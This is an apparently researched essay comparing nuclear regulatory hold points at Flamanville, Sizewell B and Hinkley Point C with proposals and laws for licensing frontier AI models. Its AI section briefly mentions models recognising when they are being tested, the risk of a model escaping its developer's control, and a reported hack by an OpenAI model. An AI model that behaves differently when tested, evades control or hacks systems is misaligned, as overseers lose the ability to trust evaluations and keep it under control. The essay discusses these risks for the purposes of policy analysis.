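| First criticality | 30 August 2024 | 2 September 2024 | 3 days | Started the chain reaction on 3 September 2024 |
| Exceed 25% power | 21 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 10 days | Passed 25% in April 2025 |
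| Exceed 80% power | 2 December 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 10 days | Reached full power on 14 December 2025 |

The first decision took so long partly because the reactor was unfinished when EDF applied. EDF updated its application nine times, the last time a week before ASN decided.

ASN could decide in three days because it already had most of what it needed. EDF had to report on its tests at least weekly. In August it had sent a review of the main circuits and the findings of its internal test committee, according to ASN's *Décision no CODEP-CAE-047644* (2024). ASN also reported carrying out five unannounced inspections. For the 80% step, EDF had to submit a first version of its evidence after the tests at 60%. As with the concrete at Hinkley Point C, the formal request came near the end of the regulator's review.

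The required evidence changed as the reactor's power increased. Before first criticality, EDF had to list the remaining tests and every known defect in important equipment that it had not fully corrected, with a justification and a deadline for each. Before exceeding 25% power, it had to show that the core protection system worked and had cautious settings. ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025) explains that core physics tests also help to calibrate this system.

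Between 25% and 80% power, EDF tested the loss of outside electricity, a manual shutdown and a sudden stop of the turbine. It also tested "islanding", in which the plant disconnects from the grid and generates only enough electricity for itself. ASNR considered the results satisfactory (ASNR, 2026).

ASN also set rules for problems found after it had agreed. If a new problem cast doubt on first criticality, EDF had to report it and propose a remedy. If ASN judged the remedy significant, its agreement lapsed and EDF had to ask again. The same could happen if EDF later shut the reactor down to correct a fault that the tests had revealed. This rule is useful because the regulator does not have to prove that its original decision was wrong.

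EDF reported a large number of significant safety events in 2024, about a third of them at level 1 on an international scale from 0 to 7. Most had human or organisational causes, and ASN linked them partly to the change from building a plant to running one. ASNR reported fewer events in 2025, but still many compared with other plants. Operating teams broke the operating rules, often because they did not fully control how the plant's systems were set up.

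Valves on the primary circuit also leaked, and heat exchangers clogged after EDF had stored them in unsuitable conditions. Salisbury CND's *Problems with French Reactor* (2025), an anti-nuclear group's repost of a press report, describes a shutdown for a valve problem starting on 19 June 2025. It also describes an unannounced exercise in August in which staff failed to restore electricity to the batteries after a simulated total loss of power. ASNR was less critical in its own review. It found that EDF had handled the leaks and clogging well, but called for significant improvements in emergency facilities and incident management.

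The leaking valves came to light because EDF was running the reactor, not because of the holds. But EDF met these problems before the reactor had ever reached full power, and the regulator could see how EDF responded before deciding on the next increase. This showed how the staff would run a reactor more clearly than any inspection before a concrete pour could have. According to World Nuclear News' *Flamanville EPR reaches full power* (2025), ASNR examined the reported events and EDF's corrections before it agreed to the 80% step.

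The three agreements after fuel loading took 23 days in total, out of about 19 months between authorisation and full power. Even that may overstate the delay they caused. EDF had permission to pass 25% power in January but did not do so until April, so the permission clearly did not hold it back. The ten days in December probably mattered more, because EDF reached full power only two days after getting permission. However, EDF was still adding to its application the day before ASNR agreed.

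ASN also let the reactor start with defects that it expected EDF to correct later. Tests had shown that heat exchangers in the cooling system performed less well than expected. EDF modified the system so that the exchangers would be adequate until the first ten-yearly inspection, and ASN required EDF to replace them by then. EDF later planned to replace them during the first refuelling shutdown, due to start in early autumn 2026, along with the reactor vessel's lid, which had a manufacturing defect.

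Older EPRs had revealed another problem, the uneven flow of water into their cores. EDF took this into account in Flamanville's safety case, but ASN still required it to submit, by the end of 2026, a design for a device to reduce the fluctuations. At Taishan 1 in China, an estimated five of more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR hits full power*. As a precaution, EDF planned to put reinforced fuel into Flamanville 3 after its first cycle. Even a complete series of tests on one reactor would not have been a good substitute for years of operation at others.

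### Sizewell B restarts in 2026

Reactors can still need the regulator's permission after commissioning. They have to shut down periodically for inspection and maintenance, and under LC 30(3) ONR can require its consent before they restart. ONR's predecessor imposed this requirement at Sizewell B on 27 March 1996, and it still applies after every such shutdown, about once every 18 months.

ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026) describes the latest case. EDF, which now runs the station, presented its plans to ONR in November 2025 and shut the reactor down on 22 May 2026. More than 1,000 temporary contract staff were due to work on the shutdown, so ONR inspected their training beforehand. Its specialists then examined the new fuel, metal components, control systems, buildings and radiation protection.

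Two problems arose in the steam generators. An electric arc had marked the metal of one, and EDF removed the defects and checked the remaining thickness. In another, an alarm had indicated a loose part during reactor shutdown. EDF found no loose part, no damage and no clear cause for the alarm. It argued that the existing safety case covered a restart, and gave the operators extra guidance. ONR's specialists accepted its argument after reviewing the inspections.

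ONR's project inspector recommended consent in a report published in July 2026, with four leak tests still to do. EDF had to finish them before or during the restart, and its internal assurance team had to give final agreement before the reactor could start. ONR relied on these internal checks because they were routine at Sizewell B, where EDF had restarted the reactor many times. The same trust would be harder to justify for a company starting its first reactor.

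### Hinkley Point C: holds still to come

Hinkley Point C will reach these stages with a new licensee. When ONR assessed the licence application in 2012, the company had submitted a draft list of hold points, some of them under LC 21(4). The inspector accepted the list for licensing but noticed that it contained few holds for active commissioning, even though the plant would then face some of its most demanding tests, including the loss of outside electricity and a sudden drop in most of the demand for its power.

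The inspector planned to ask whether the company should add holds as the power increased and before the harder tests. It is unclear what the project has since decided. These holds would be in addition to ONR's usual ones on the arrival of fuel and the start of operation. The French holds at 25% and 80% power are an obvious model, and ONR already meets its French counterpart in a forum of EPR regulators. First, though, NNB GenCo has to resolve the remaining open points on the reactor vessel in time for hot functional testing.

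Experience from Flamanville 3 may shorten some of the work at Hinkley Point C. ONR lets a licensee use results from "first plant only tests" if it can justify relying on them. These tests measure how a design behaves, and later plants may not need to repeat them. Flamanville's results could be used for the general behaviour of an EPR core, but they could not show that a particular valve at Hinkley Point C does not leak or that the plant's operators follow their instructions.

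NNB GenCo's early plans addressed the weakness that later appeared among Flamanville's staff. They called for a commissioning team of about 150, with roughly 40% drawn from the people who would run the station, and for sending some staff to Flamanville during its tests. The company also promised detailed commissioning arrangements at least 12 months before inactive commissioning, which it defined as starting when the first auxiliary transformer received power. This definition gives ONR a clear starting point for the plant as a whole, but judging by the Sizewell B crane, ONR will probably need one for each system too.

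Hinkley Point C was still under construction in autumn 2026. A boring machine had just finished a 620-metre tunnel for returning fish to the sea, according to World Nuclear News' *Hinkley Point C completes 620-metre tunnel for fish* (2026).

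## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over what nuclear permissions cost

Hinkley Point C has also supplied many of the examples in an argument over whether Britain regulates nuclear building too heavily. In February 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a taskforce to reform the system. John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led it and delivered 47 recommendations that November. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and regards regulation as central to its decline. He says he does not want to weaken nuclear safety, and blames ministers and the industry as well as regulators.

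### Fingleton's case

Fingleton starts from incentives. The system punishes regulators and operators for failures but cannot reward them for successes, so both become too cautious. They protect themselves with elaborate procedures, which then replace judgement, because people can excuse a poor result by pointing to an excellent process. Nobody gains much from keeping costs down either. Many contracts repay a company's expenses and add a profit, and nuclear projects are too big and too unlike one another for competition to limit what they cost.

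He thinks this makes safety cases worse. Licensees should write them for the people who run the plant, but some safety cases have become so long that no single person can read and understand them. Licensees write them to get the regulator's approval, often with consultants who profit from the complexity, and some regulators hire consultants to assess them.

One licensee told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought ONR would dislike the change. ONR told the taskforce that nobody had asked it. The example supports the claim about excessive caution, but the licensee was responding to a demand that ONR had never made.

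Fingleton is more persuasive about a radiation target. ONR gives its inspectors "basic safety objectives", levels below which they need not press for further improvement. For a person outside the site, the objective is 0.02 millisieverts a year. ONR derived it by dividing a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, which the Health and Safety Executive proposes as broadly acceptable, by the 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert that the standard model of radiation harm assumes. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

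Defenders of the target reply that inspectors use it only to decide when to stop pressing for lower doses. The legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert, 50 times the target. But ONR also says that its objectives reflect modern standards, so companies design to meet them. A licensee that meets the objective must still reduce doses further if that is reasonably practicable.

### Did hold points cause any of the delay?

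Fingleton says very little about hold points. He describes nuclear site licensing as a stringent form of permissioning, but he does not name any hold point as a cause of delay in his chapters on the regulatory system, its complexity and its approach to risk. The term appears under the construction phase in a diagram of how four countries approve reactors.

He thinks the licence conditions are already flexible enough for licensees to use ordinary methods for ordinary hazards, though few do. He would leave a review of the standard conditions until 2030.

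His examples mostly concern other kinds of decision.

| Case | What happened | Kind of decision | Reported cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinkley Point C control systems | EDF added a third protection system to the French design | Design requirement | Hundreds of millions of pounds |
| Hinkley Point C fish protection | The project had to include three protective systems | Planning consent | £700 million |
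| Hinkley Point C groundwater | The discharge permit took ten months to settle | Environmental permit | Three months and about £60 million |
| Hinkley Point C temporary combustion plant | The permit took two and a half years, against an expected six months | Environmental permit | No cost given |
| Asbestos removal at Winfrith, a closed reactor site | After a change of regulator, the site lost approval for its work plan | Asbestos licensing | 12 months and about £8.5 million |
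| Advanced Boiling Water Reactor | Inspectors challenged the position of the used fuel pool | Generic Design Assessment | "Significant" time and cost, with no figure |

In the last case, some ONR inspectors cited a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One way to meet the objection required a 230-metre-long ramp structure. The designer eventually won acceptance for the original layout. No site or licensee was involved, so no hold point could have caused the delay.

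The groundwater permit is the closest of these to a hold point. It came late, so the contractor had to redesign the excavation and change the order of work, at an implied cost of about £20 million for each month of delay. An ONR consent that came three months late could plausibly cost as much, so worrying about holds is reasonable, but the review does not show that this happened. ONR's known permissions at Hinkley Point C each took less than three months from the formal request, and no published account shows workers waiting for one.

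This does not make hold points free, because preparing the evidence costs money even if the consent arrives on time.

Hold points also give inspectors influence over the design. A licensee knows that ONR can later withhold consent, so it may add equipment now to avoid an argument. The accounts would then show a more expensive design but no delay. Fingleton found that licensees often behave this way because they expect a challenge to take more effort than the extra work. This makes it hard to separate the cost of design demands from the cost of hold points.

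Licensees can win such arguments, though. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for less demanding earthquake controls on a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

### How much do the Hinkley Point C examples prove?

The complaint that Britain made EDF redesign a reactor is largely about the control systems. French regulators accepted two separate protection systems at Flamanville 3. To meet British expectations, EDF had to add a third that does not use computers. This required 76 more equipment cabinets for each reactor and control panels twice the size. The extra equipment and a stricter safety classification also required more air conditioning, which added two floors to the buildings that house the safety systems. According to Fingleton, designing the third system took over a decade.

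The likely defence of the third system is that it has no computers, so it could still work if a software fault disabled the other two. ONR can also point out that it sets goals and lets the licensee choose how to meet them. Fingleton argues that companies treat an inspector's expectations as requirements, whatever their legal status. But he does not estimate how much risk the third system removes, so he has not shown that the cost was disproportionate.

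The fish example is weaker than it looks because it may compare the cost of three systems with the benefit of one. Fingleton sets the £700 million cost of all three against very small savings, including 0.083 salmon a year. But *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026) attributes savings of this size to the underwater speakers alone, which Fingleton prices at £50 million. The total also includes £500 million for the cooling-water intake heads, and a plant cooled by the sea would have needed intakes of some kind anyway.

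Even at face value, the priced examples from Hinkley Point C total roughly £1 billion to £1.7 billion. That would be about 2 to 4% of the estimated cost of Sizewell C, which uses the same reactor design, though the figures may use different price years. Fingleton's larger claim therefore depends on the cumulative effect of many small, cautious decisions, and nobody has measured that effect.

The high costs have other explanations. Fingleton himself notes huge overruns at Olkiluoto in Finland, Flamanville in France and Vogtle in the United States, all under different regulators. Ministers have pointed out that 22 years passed between first criticality at Sizewell B and the start of work at Hinkley Point C. Much of the skilled workforce retired or left in that time, and the project has had to pay to train a new one.

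His case studies are also hard to check, because he does not cite the evidence behind them, partly so that people could speak openly.

Environmental groups told the taskforce that high costs came mainly from developers failing to plan enough for nature protection. Edie's *Plans to shake up Natural England and Environment Agency spark green backlash* (2026) reports a similar criticism of a wider government review of public bodies. Legal and planning specialists argued that ministers had misdiagnosed the main causes of construction delay, which lay in deeper failures in the planning system. This is another reason to doubt that nuclear safety permissions are the main problem, although the criticism concerned the environmental bodies and not ONR.

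ONR has hardly disputed the diagnosis. ONR (2025) welcomed the interim report's praise for ONR's expertise and the report's emphasis on regulatory independence. In September 2025 ONR (2025) told the taskforce that companies could already test novel ideas with inspectors in "sandboxes", without formal permissioning. After the final report, it said it was ready to remove unnecessary burdens while keeping rigorous safety standards. Ministers were about to revise ONR's powers, which gave it reason to be tactful, so its welcome is weak evidence that Fingleton is right.

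### Does a consent take responsibility away from the operator?

In law, it does not, because the licensee remains responsible for safety whatever ONR has permitted.

The more serious argument is that a company that must satisfy an inspector may start asking only whether the inspector will accept the plant, not whether it is safe. Fingleton warns that complicated safety cases and outsourced assessment can blur the roles of operator and inspector and weaken the operator's accountability. When many people have reviewed a decision, each can assume that someone else checked the difficult part.

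Hinkley Point C offers some evidence against this. NNB GenCo's internal reviews of the first reactor vessel were more than a formality, and the company still had to deal with its faulty concrete work in 2017 despite having ONR's consent.

But the consent probably did make ONR's position more awkward, because it then had to find fault with arrangements it had already judged good enough. A regulator may be slower to admit that it was wrong to approve something, because the admission could damage its reputation.

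Removing the consent might not solve the problem, because a company can still write its safety case to please inspectors who only visit and advise. Fingleton also wants regulators to tell licensees when they are doing too much, which would involve ONR more in the licensee's choices. The most important safeguards are that the company finishes its own review first and that inspectors avoid designing the solution. ONR already asks for both in its guidance. Without a comparison of similar work done with and without consents, it is impossible to say how often these safeguards fail.

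### What the government accepted in March 2026

In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to implement the reforms by the end of 2027, if Parliament had time for the legislation. The Chancellor had already accepted all 47 recommendations in principle.

In March 2026, ONR became the lead regulator for significant nuclear projects that involve several regulators. It is the developer's single point of contact and coordinates the other regulators' decisions. This should help in cases such as the groundwater permit, but coordination alone does not let ONR overrule the Environment Agency.

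A new Nuclear Commission is supposed to settle such disputes. Fingleton proposed a commission of five full-time members, chaired by the chief nuclear inspector, with the final say on substantial regulatory decisions. Ministers described a body that would resolve issues on which regulators cannot agree and have a mandate to act on contentious matters. A disputed consent for a new reactor might well go to the commission Fingleton proposed. It is less clear whether a licensee could take a refusal to the government's version if ONR was the only regulator involved.

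The government also wants to stop people applying nuclear procedures to hazards that have no bearing on nuclear safety, such as ordinary scaffolding and lifting equipment. It will support licensees and regulators in disapplying licence conditions where they are irrelevant. This is sensible in principle, but lifting equipment is a tricky example, as the mistake with the crane at Sizewell B showed. Somebody will have to decide which cranes have no bearing on nuclear safety and when that changes.

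Ministers seem to have been more cautious than their adviser on the ALARP test. Fingleton wanted to replace "gross disproportion" with a broader test of what is proportionate. The UK government said it would define the existing term in legislation, after consulting on how to keep workers and the public protected.

### A safety regulator with a growth objective

Ministers went further than Fingleton on ONR's purpose. He wrote that regulators cannot weigh the climate benefits of nuclear power in individual decisions, and that the government should consider them when it defines tolerable risk. Ministers plan to give ONR a statutory objective to further the government's growth, climate and national security goals. ONR could then consider these goals when carrying out its functions, which presumably include deciding whether to release a hold.

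There is a good argument for this. A regulator that considers only the risk of an accident ignores the harm from opening a power station late. Fingleton estimates that one Hinkley Point C reactor could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas.

The danger is clearest at a hold point. Suppose inspectors doubt the evidence for a component and each month of delay costs £20 million. Under ALARP, they can already consider the cost of a particular safety measure. The new growth objective would also let the company argue that the economy needs the plant, and its case would grow stronger as it spent more. ONR imposes early holds partly to avoid this kind of pressure. If ONR released the hold in this example, outsiders could not easily tell whether it did so because of the evidence or the growth objective.

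Some people told the taskforce that they feared for ONR's independence if it reported to a government department that promotes nuclear power. Fingleton made no recommendation on this, but he insisted that ONR's safety decisions should remain free from outside intervention. He made speed and cost-effectiveness secondary duties for his proposed commission, ranking them below safety. Much will depend on whether the legislation also puts safety above ONR's new objective.

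Ministers have said that safety standards will stay in line with international norms. But ONR's chair and chief inspector have already promised a change of attitude, saying in their plan for 2026/27 that ONR would become "less risk-averse" and less bureaucratic. That could remove pointless work, but it could also make an inspector hesitate before refusing a consent.

### ONR's plan, and the position in December 2026

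In a letter from HM Treasury in March 2026, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, asked regulators and companies to explain within six months how they would change and what time and cost savings they expected. ONR's chief inspector, Mike Finnerty, told S&P Global in June that regulators had to reshape how they work (*'Real urgency' for increased regulatory certainty*, 2026).

ONR published its reply in September. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes the main changes:

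- a Lead Nuclear Regulator Group to resolve disagreements earlier
- a forum for chief executives from industry, government and regulators
- revised guidance to help companies write clearer and more proportionate safety cases
- a more flexible approach to Generic Design Assessment
- work on regulating several reactors of one design as a fleet

ONR was also reviewing its own processes to find where it could streamline decisions. That review could affect hold points, but none of the announced changes abolishes them. ONR had already used a lighter permission for the second reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C.

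The wider programme moved slowly. At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the promised clarifications, including on the definition of risk, were more than 90 days late.

None of the main legislation appears to have passed by early December 2026. In Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), published in September, ONR described itself as the interim lead regulator until Parliament could create the commission. That summer, the UK government's *Regulation Update* (2026) listed as "upcoming" a separate Regulating for Growth Bill, which would strengthen regulators' existing duty to consider growth. In late November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock,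 2026) still gave the end of 2027 as the target for completing the overhaul.

ONR can change its guidance without waiting for Parliament. It consulted over the summer on new Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge safety cases, and expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). Inspectors also use the principles to decide whether to release a hold, so the revision could make a hold easier to pass without any change to the licence conditions.

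## From 2023: proposals to license AI, and the laws and company thresholds that followed

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, researchers and some AI companies' staff began to propose that developers should need permission to release a powerful model, and perhaps to train one. Their proposals mainly covered foundation models, which a developer trains on a broad range of data and other people adapt to many uses. The most capable foundation models are called frontier models.

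### A licence to release, and perhaps another to train

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) worried that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly. After release, the developer cannot reliably control how people use the model or stop copies from spreading. Fines come only after the harm, so they considered requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely. To get one, the developer would have to show that it met safety standards, including tests for dangerous capabilities and scrutiny by outside experts. They did not say which agency should grant the licence.

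Anderljung and colleagues also thought a hold at release might come too late. Someone could steal or leak the model first, and developers use new models internally, some of which may never go on general release. They therefore suggested a second licence, for development. A developer might need good security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Because training can take months and companies save copies of the model as it proceeds, they also suggested testing it partway through.

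An AI licence could cover a company or an activity. In British nuclear law, the site licence binds the company and each consent allows one stage of work. An AI regulator would probably need both, because licensing a company would reveal little about its next model, and licensing only models would leave the regulator with little control over the company between models.

Anderljung and colleagues listed several objections themselves. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive, and that early rules might become fixed before anyone understood the technology. Regulation could slow safety research as well as other work. An agency with too few experts might come to depend on the companies it regulated, and established companies could gain power over new ones. This last objection deserves some weight because the paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and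 Microsoft, though not all contributors necessarily endorsed every claim.

### Would drug approval work for AI?

Other proposals followed the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug, largely on the evidence of the company's own trials. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applied lessons from this system to foundation models. Its main approval point would come before a model reached the market. The institute also wanted regulators to examine important safety evidence directly and to keep checking models after release.

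The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group, thought the FDA's approach suited finished applications better than foundation models. A regulator can test whether an AI tool for reading X-rays is safe and effective because it knows what the tool is for, but a foundation model has no single use to test. AI Now did like that approval before sale makes the manufacturer prove a product is safe, rather than leaving the public to prove harm afterwards.

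In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered FDA-style regulation, in which an agency would approve a frontier model only after a required minimum of experiments. They found several problems: the product is hard to define, nobody knows all the ways it could do harm, the harm may spread beyond its users, and many companies may work on one system. They did not rule out approval, but thought governments should first learn from other forms of regulation and improve the tests.

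These problems are less serious for a regulator that only has to decide on the next step. ONR did not have to predict 60 years of operation before it let workers pour the first concrete at Hinkley Point C. An AI regulator could similarly allow a company to use a model internally without judging every possible public use. The company would still have to define that step clearly, and the pump casing at Hinkley Point C shows how easily a definition can go wrong.

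### Proving that a risk is below a limit

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) drew on nuclear regulation to propose that regulators name the main categories of risk and set a limit for each. Before developing or deploying a high-risk system, a company would have to show that its activities kept each risk below the limit.

Their example limits were 1 in 100,000 for both AI-enabled biological weapons and a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. As a precedent, they cited the American requirement that core damage in a reactor be expected less than once in 10,000 years.

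The company could use evidence about the model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. It could also show that it had emergency plans and good information security. This approach is similar to a British safety case, except that under ALARP a licensee may have to keep reducing a risk that is already below a limit, while an AI developer could apparently stop reducing the risk once it reached the limit.

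It is unclear how anyone would calculate the numbers. Engineers can estimate the chance of core damage partly from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but nobody had comparable data for AI models in 2024. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that models could sometimes recognise a test, which makes good behaviour during testing less convincing. They thought that research on models' internal workings could not yet meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Their example limits do not specify a period, so 1 in 100,000 could mean per year or per model. In practice, a regulator would have to judge an argument, as ONR does, and the number might make that judgement look more precise than it was.

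### Bills in Congress

Licensing had influential supporters in Washington in 2023. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, called for a licensing regime covering both models and the computing power used to build them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal outlined a regime that an independent body would run.

In September 2025, the two senators introduced a less demanding bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covered systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to join a U.S. Department of Energy testing programme and hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns during training) on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day.

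This resembles a hold point, except that no official would decide whether to release it. The department would test systems and report the risks to the developer. The bill set no standard that a system had to pass, so a developer with an alarming report could apparently deploy its system anyway. The ban also didn't cover internal deployment, because the bill defined deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody. The bill left licensing for later, giving the energy secretary 360 days to recommend permanent rules, including any licensing requirements.

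In July 2026, after an OpenAI model carried out a hack, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bipartisan House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could also restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). These powers are more like ONR's power to order a shutdown under LC 31 than like a hold point.

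In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge a decision in federal court and would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published any text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

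Much would depend on what happens if the government does nothing. If a company may release a model unless an official objects, a slow or understaffed agency will let dangerous models through. Under LC 19(4), work must wait until ONR consents, so a slow regulator delays it instead.

In a letter on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to go further and require binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The day before, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

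The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would do the same, but only for three years.

### The states choose disclosure

California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the resulting bill, SB 53, "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

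SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces its text. Most of the law's duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the risks when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. When it releases a model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

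A company does not need the state's approval to release a model. It may publish its report when it releases the model, so officials may have no time to react. It normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required a yearly independent audit. The amendments of March 2026 removed both requirements, and the Act will now take effect on 1 January 2027.

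Under the amended Act's one advance restriction, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the statement contains the company's names, addresses and major owners, so a company could file it without providing any evidence that its model was safe.

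The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which sets out the amendments, requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A company needs a new state office's agreement to use a different schedule for reporting on internal use, but the office cannot decide whether the company uses the model. The office can also make further rules, which is a little like ONR's power to write licence conditions. The law's examples concern reporting and publication, though, so a rule that created a hold point would probably exceed the office's powers.

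Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that governments risk entrenching bad policies if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. Disclosure at least gives lawmakers evidence for later laws.

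These are good arguments against detailed technical rules, but less so against holds. LC 19(4) does not specify how thick a wall should be, so its wording can stay the same through many changes in technology. A hold does need a regulator that can judge the justification, and that need is a better reason for a state to start with disclosure.

### Europe, China and the United Kingdom

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will, which could be before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's agreement to train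 or release the model.

The Commission can intervene afterwards by requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these powers, a year after the developers' duties began.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to define in advance which risks they will accept, and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release. The report is something like a safety case, but developers can release the model before the office accepts it.

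China comes closest to requiring consent. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities. This is legally a filing, but officials review the service and can withhold registration, so companies treat it as approval. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, which suggests a government can apply a hold to many AI launches.

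But the Chinese evidence is narrower than a safety case. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company tests its service with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, so a pass is weak evidence that a model could not escape its developer's control. The rules also exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they do not cover training or internal deployment.

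The UK appears to have no law that requires permission to train or release an AI model. The government's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but only by agreement with the developers, and it cannot stop a release. Ministers promised in July 2024 to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

| Rules | Must an authority agree before release? | What the authority receives | Can it order withdrawal? |
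|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Notice of models above the threshold; incident reports | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | No | Summaries of internal risks; incident reports | No such power in the Act, only fines |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, but the developer must first file details of its ownership | Summaries of internal risks; incident reports | No such power in the Act, only fines |
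| China, public generative AI services | In practice, yes | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Yes, it can suspend a service |
| UK | No | Whatever developers agree to share | No general power over models |

### Holds that developers set and release themselves

Outside China, a model's developer usually decides whether to release it, although the US government intervened in some releases in 2026. The leading developers have published frameworks that tie this decision to capability thresholds. A threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as giving a person with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon. The company tests its models for signs of this ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards before the next stage.

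Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's stricter protections can apply even if tests are inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. This rule is sensible because proof of the danger might come only after someone had misused the model.

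The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before deployment, while one with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. An internal advisory group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership decided. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

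The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a safety case, a term also used in nuclear regulation, for a model that reached a "critical capability level". An internal governance body had to find the case adequate before the model could be released externally. For some models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal deployment.

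These reviews resemble NNB GenCo's internal reviews of its first reactor vessel, except that NNB GenCo then had to convince ONR. An AI developer chooses the threshold, designs most of the tests and decides whether the result is good enough, often while competitors are about to release their own models.

A company can also change the threshold or the promise attached to it. Anthropic originally committed to pausing training or withholding a model if the necessary safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional form of this promise, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if others continued. The argument may be correct, but it applies to almost any self-imposed hold in a competitive market. A regulator could largely avoid the problem, at least within one country, by imposing the hold on every developer.

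SB 53 gives the companies' promises some legal force. A large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This is a little like a nuclear licensee's duty to implement its own arrangements, which is the basis for ONR's derived powers. But the developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A nuclear licensee can't make such a change on its own once ONR has approved its arrangements.

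## 2026: the first government holds on AI models, and pauses by developers

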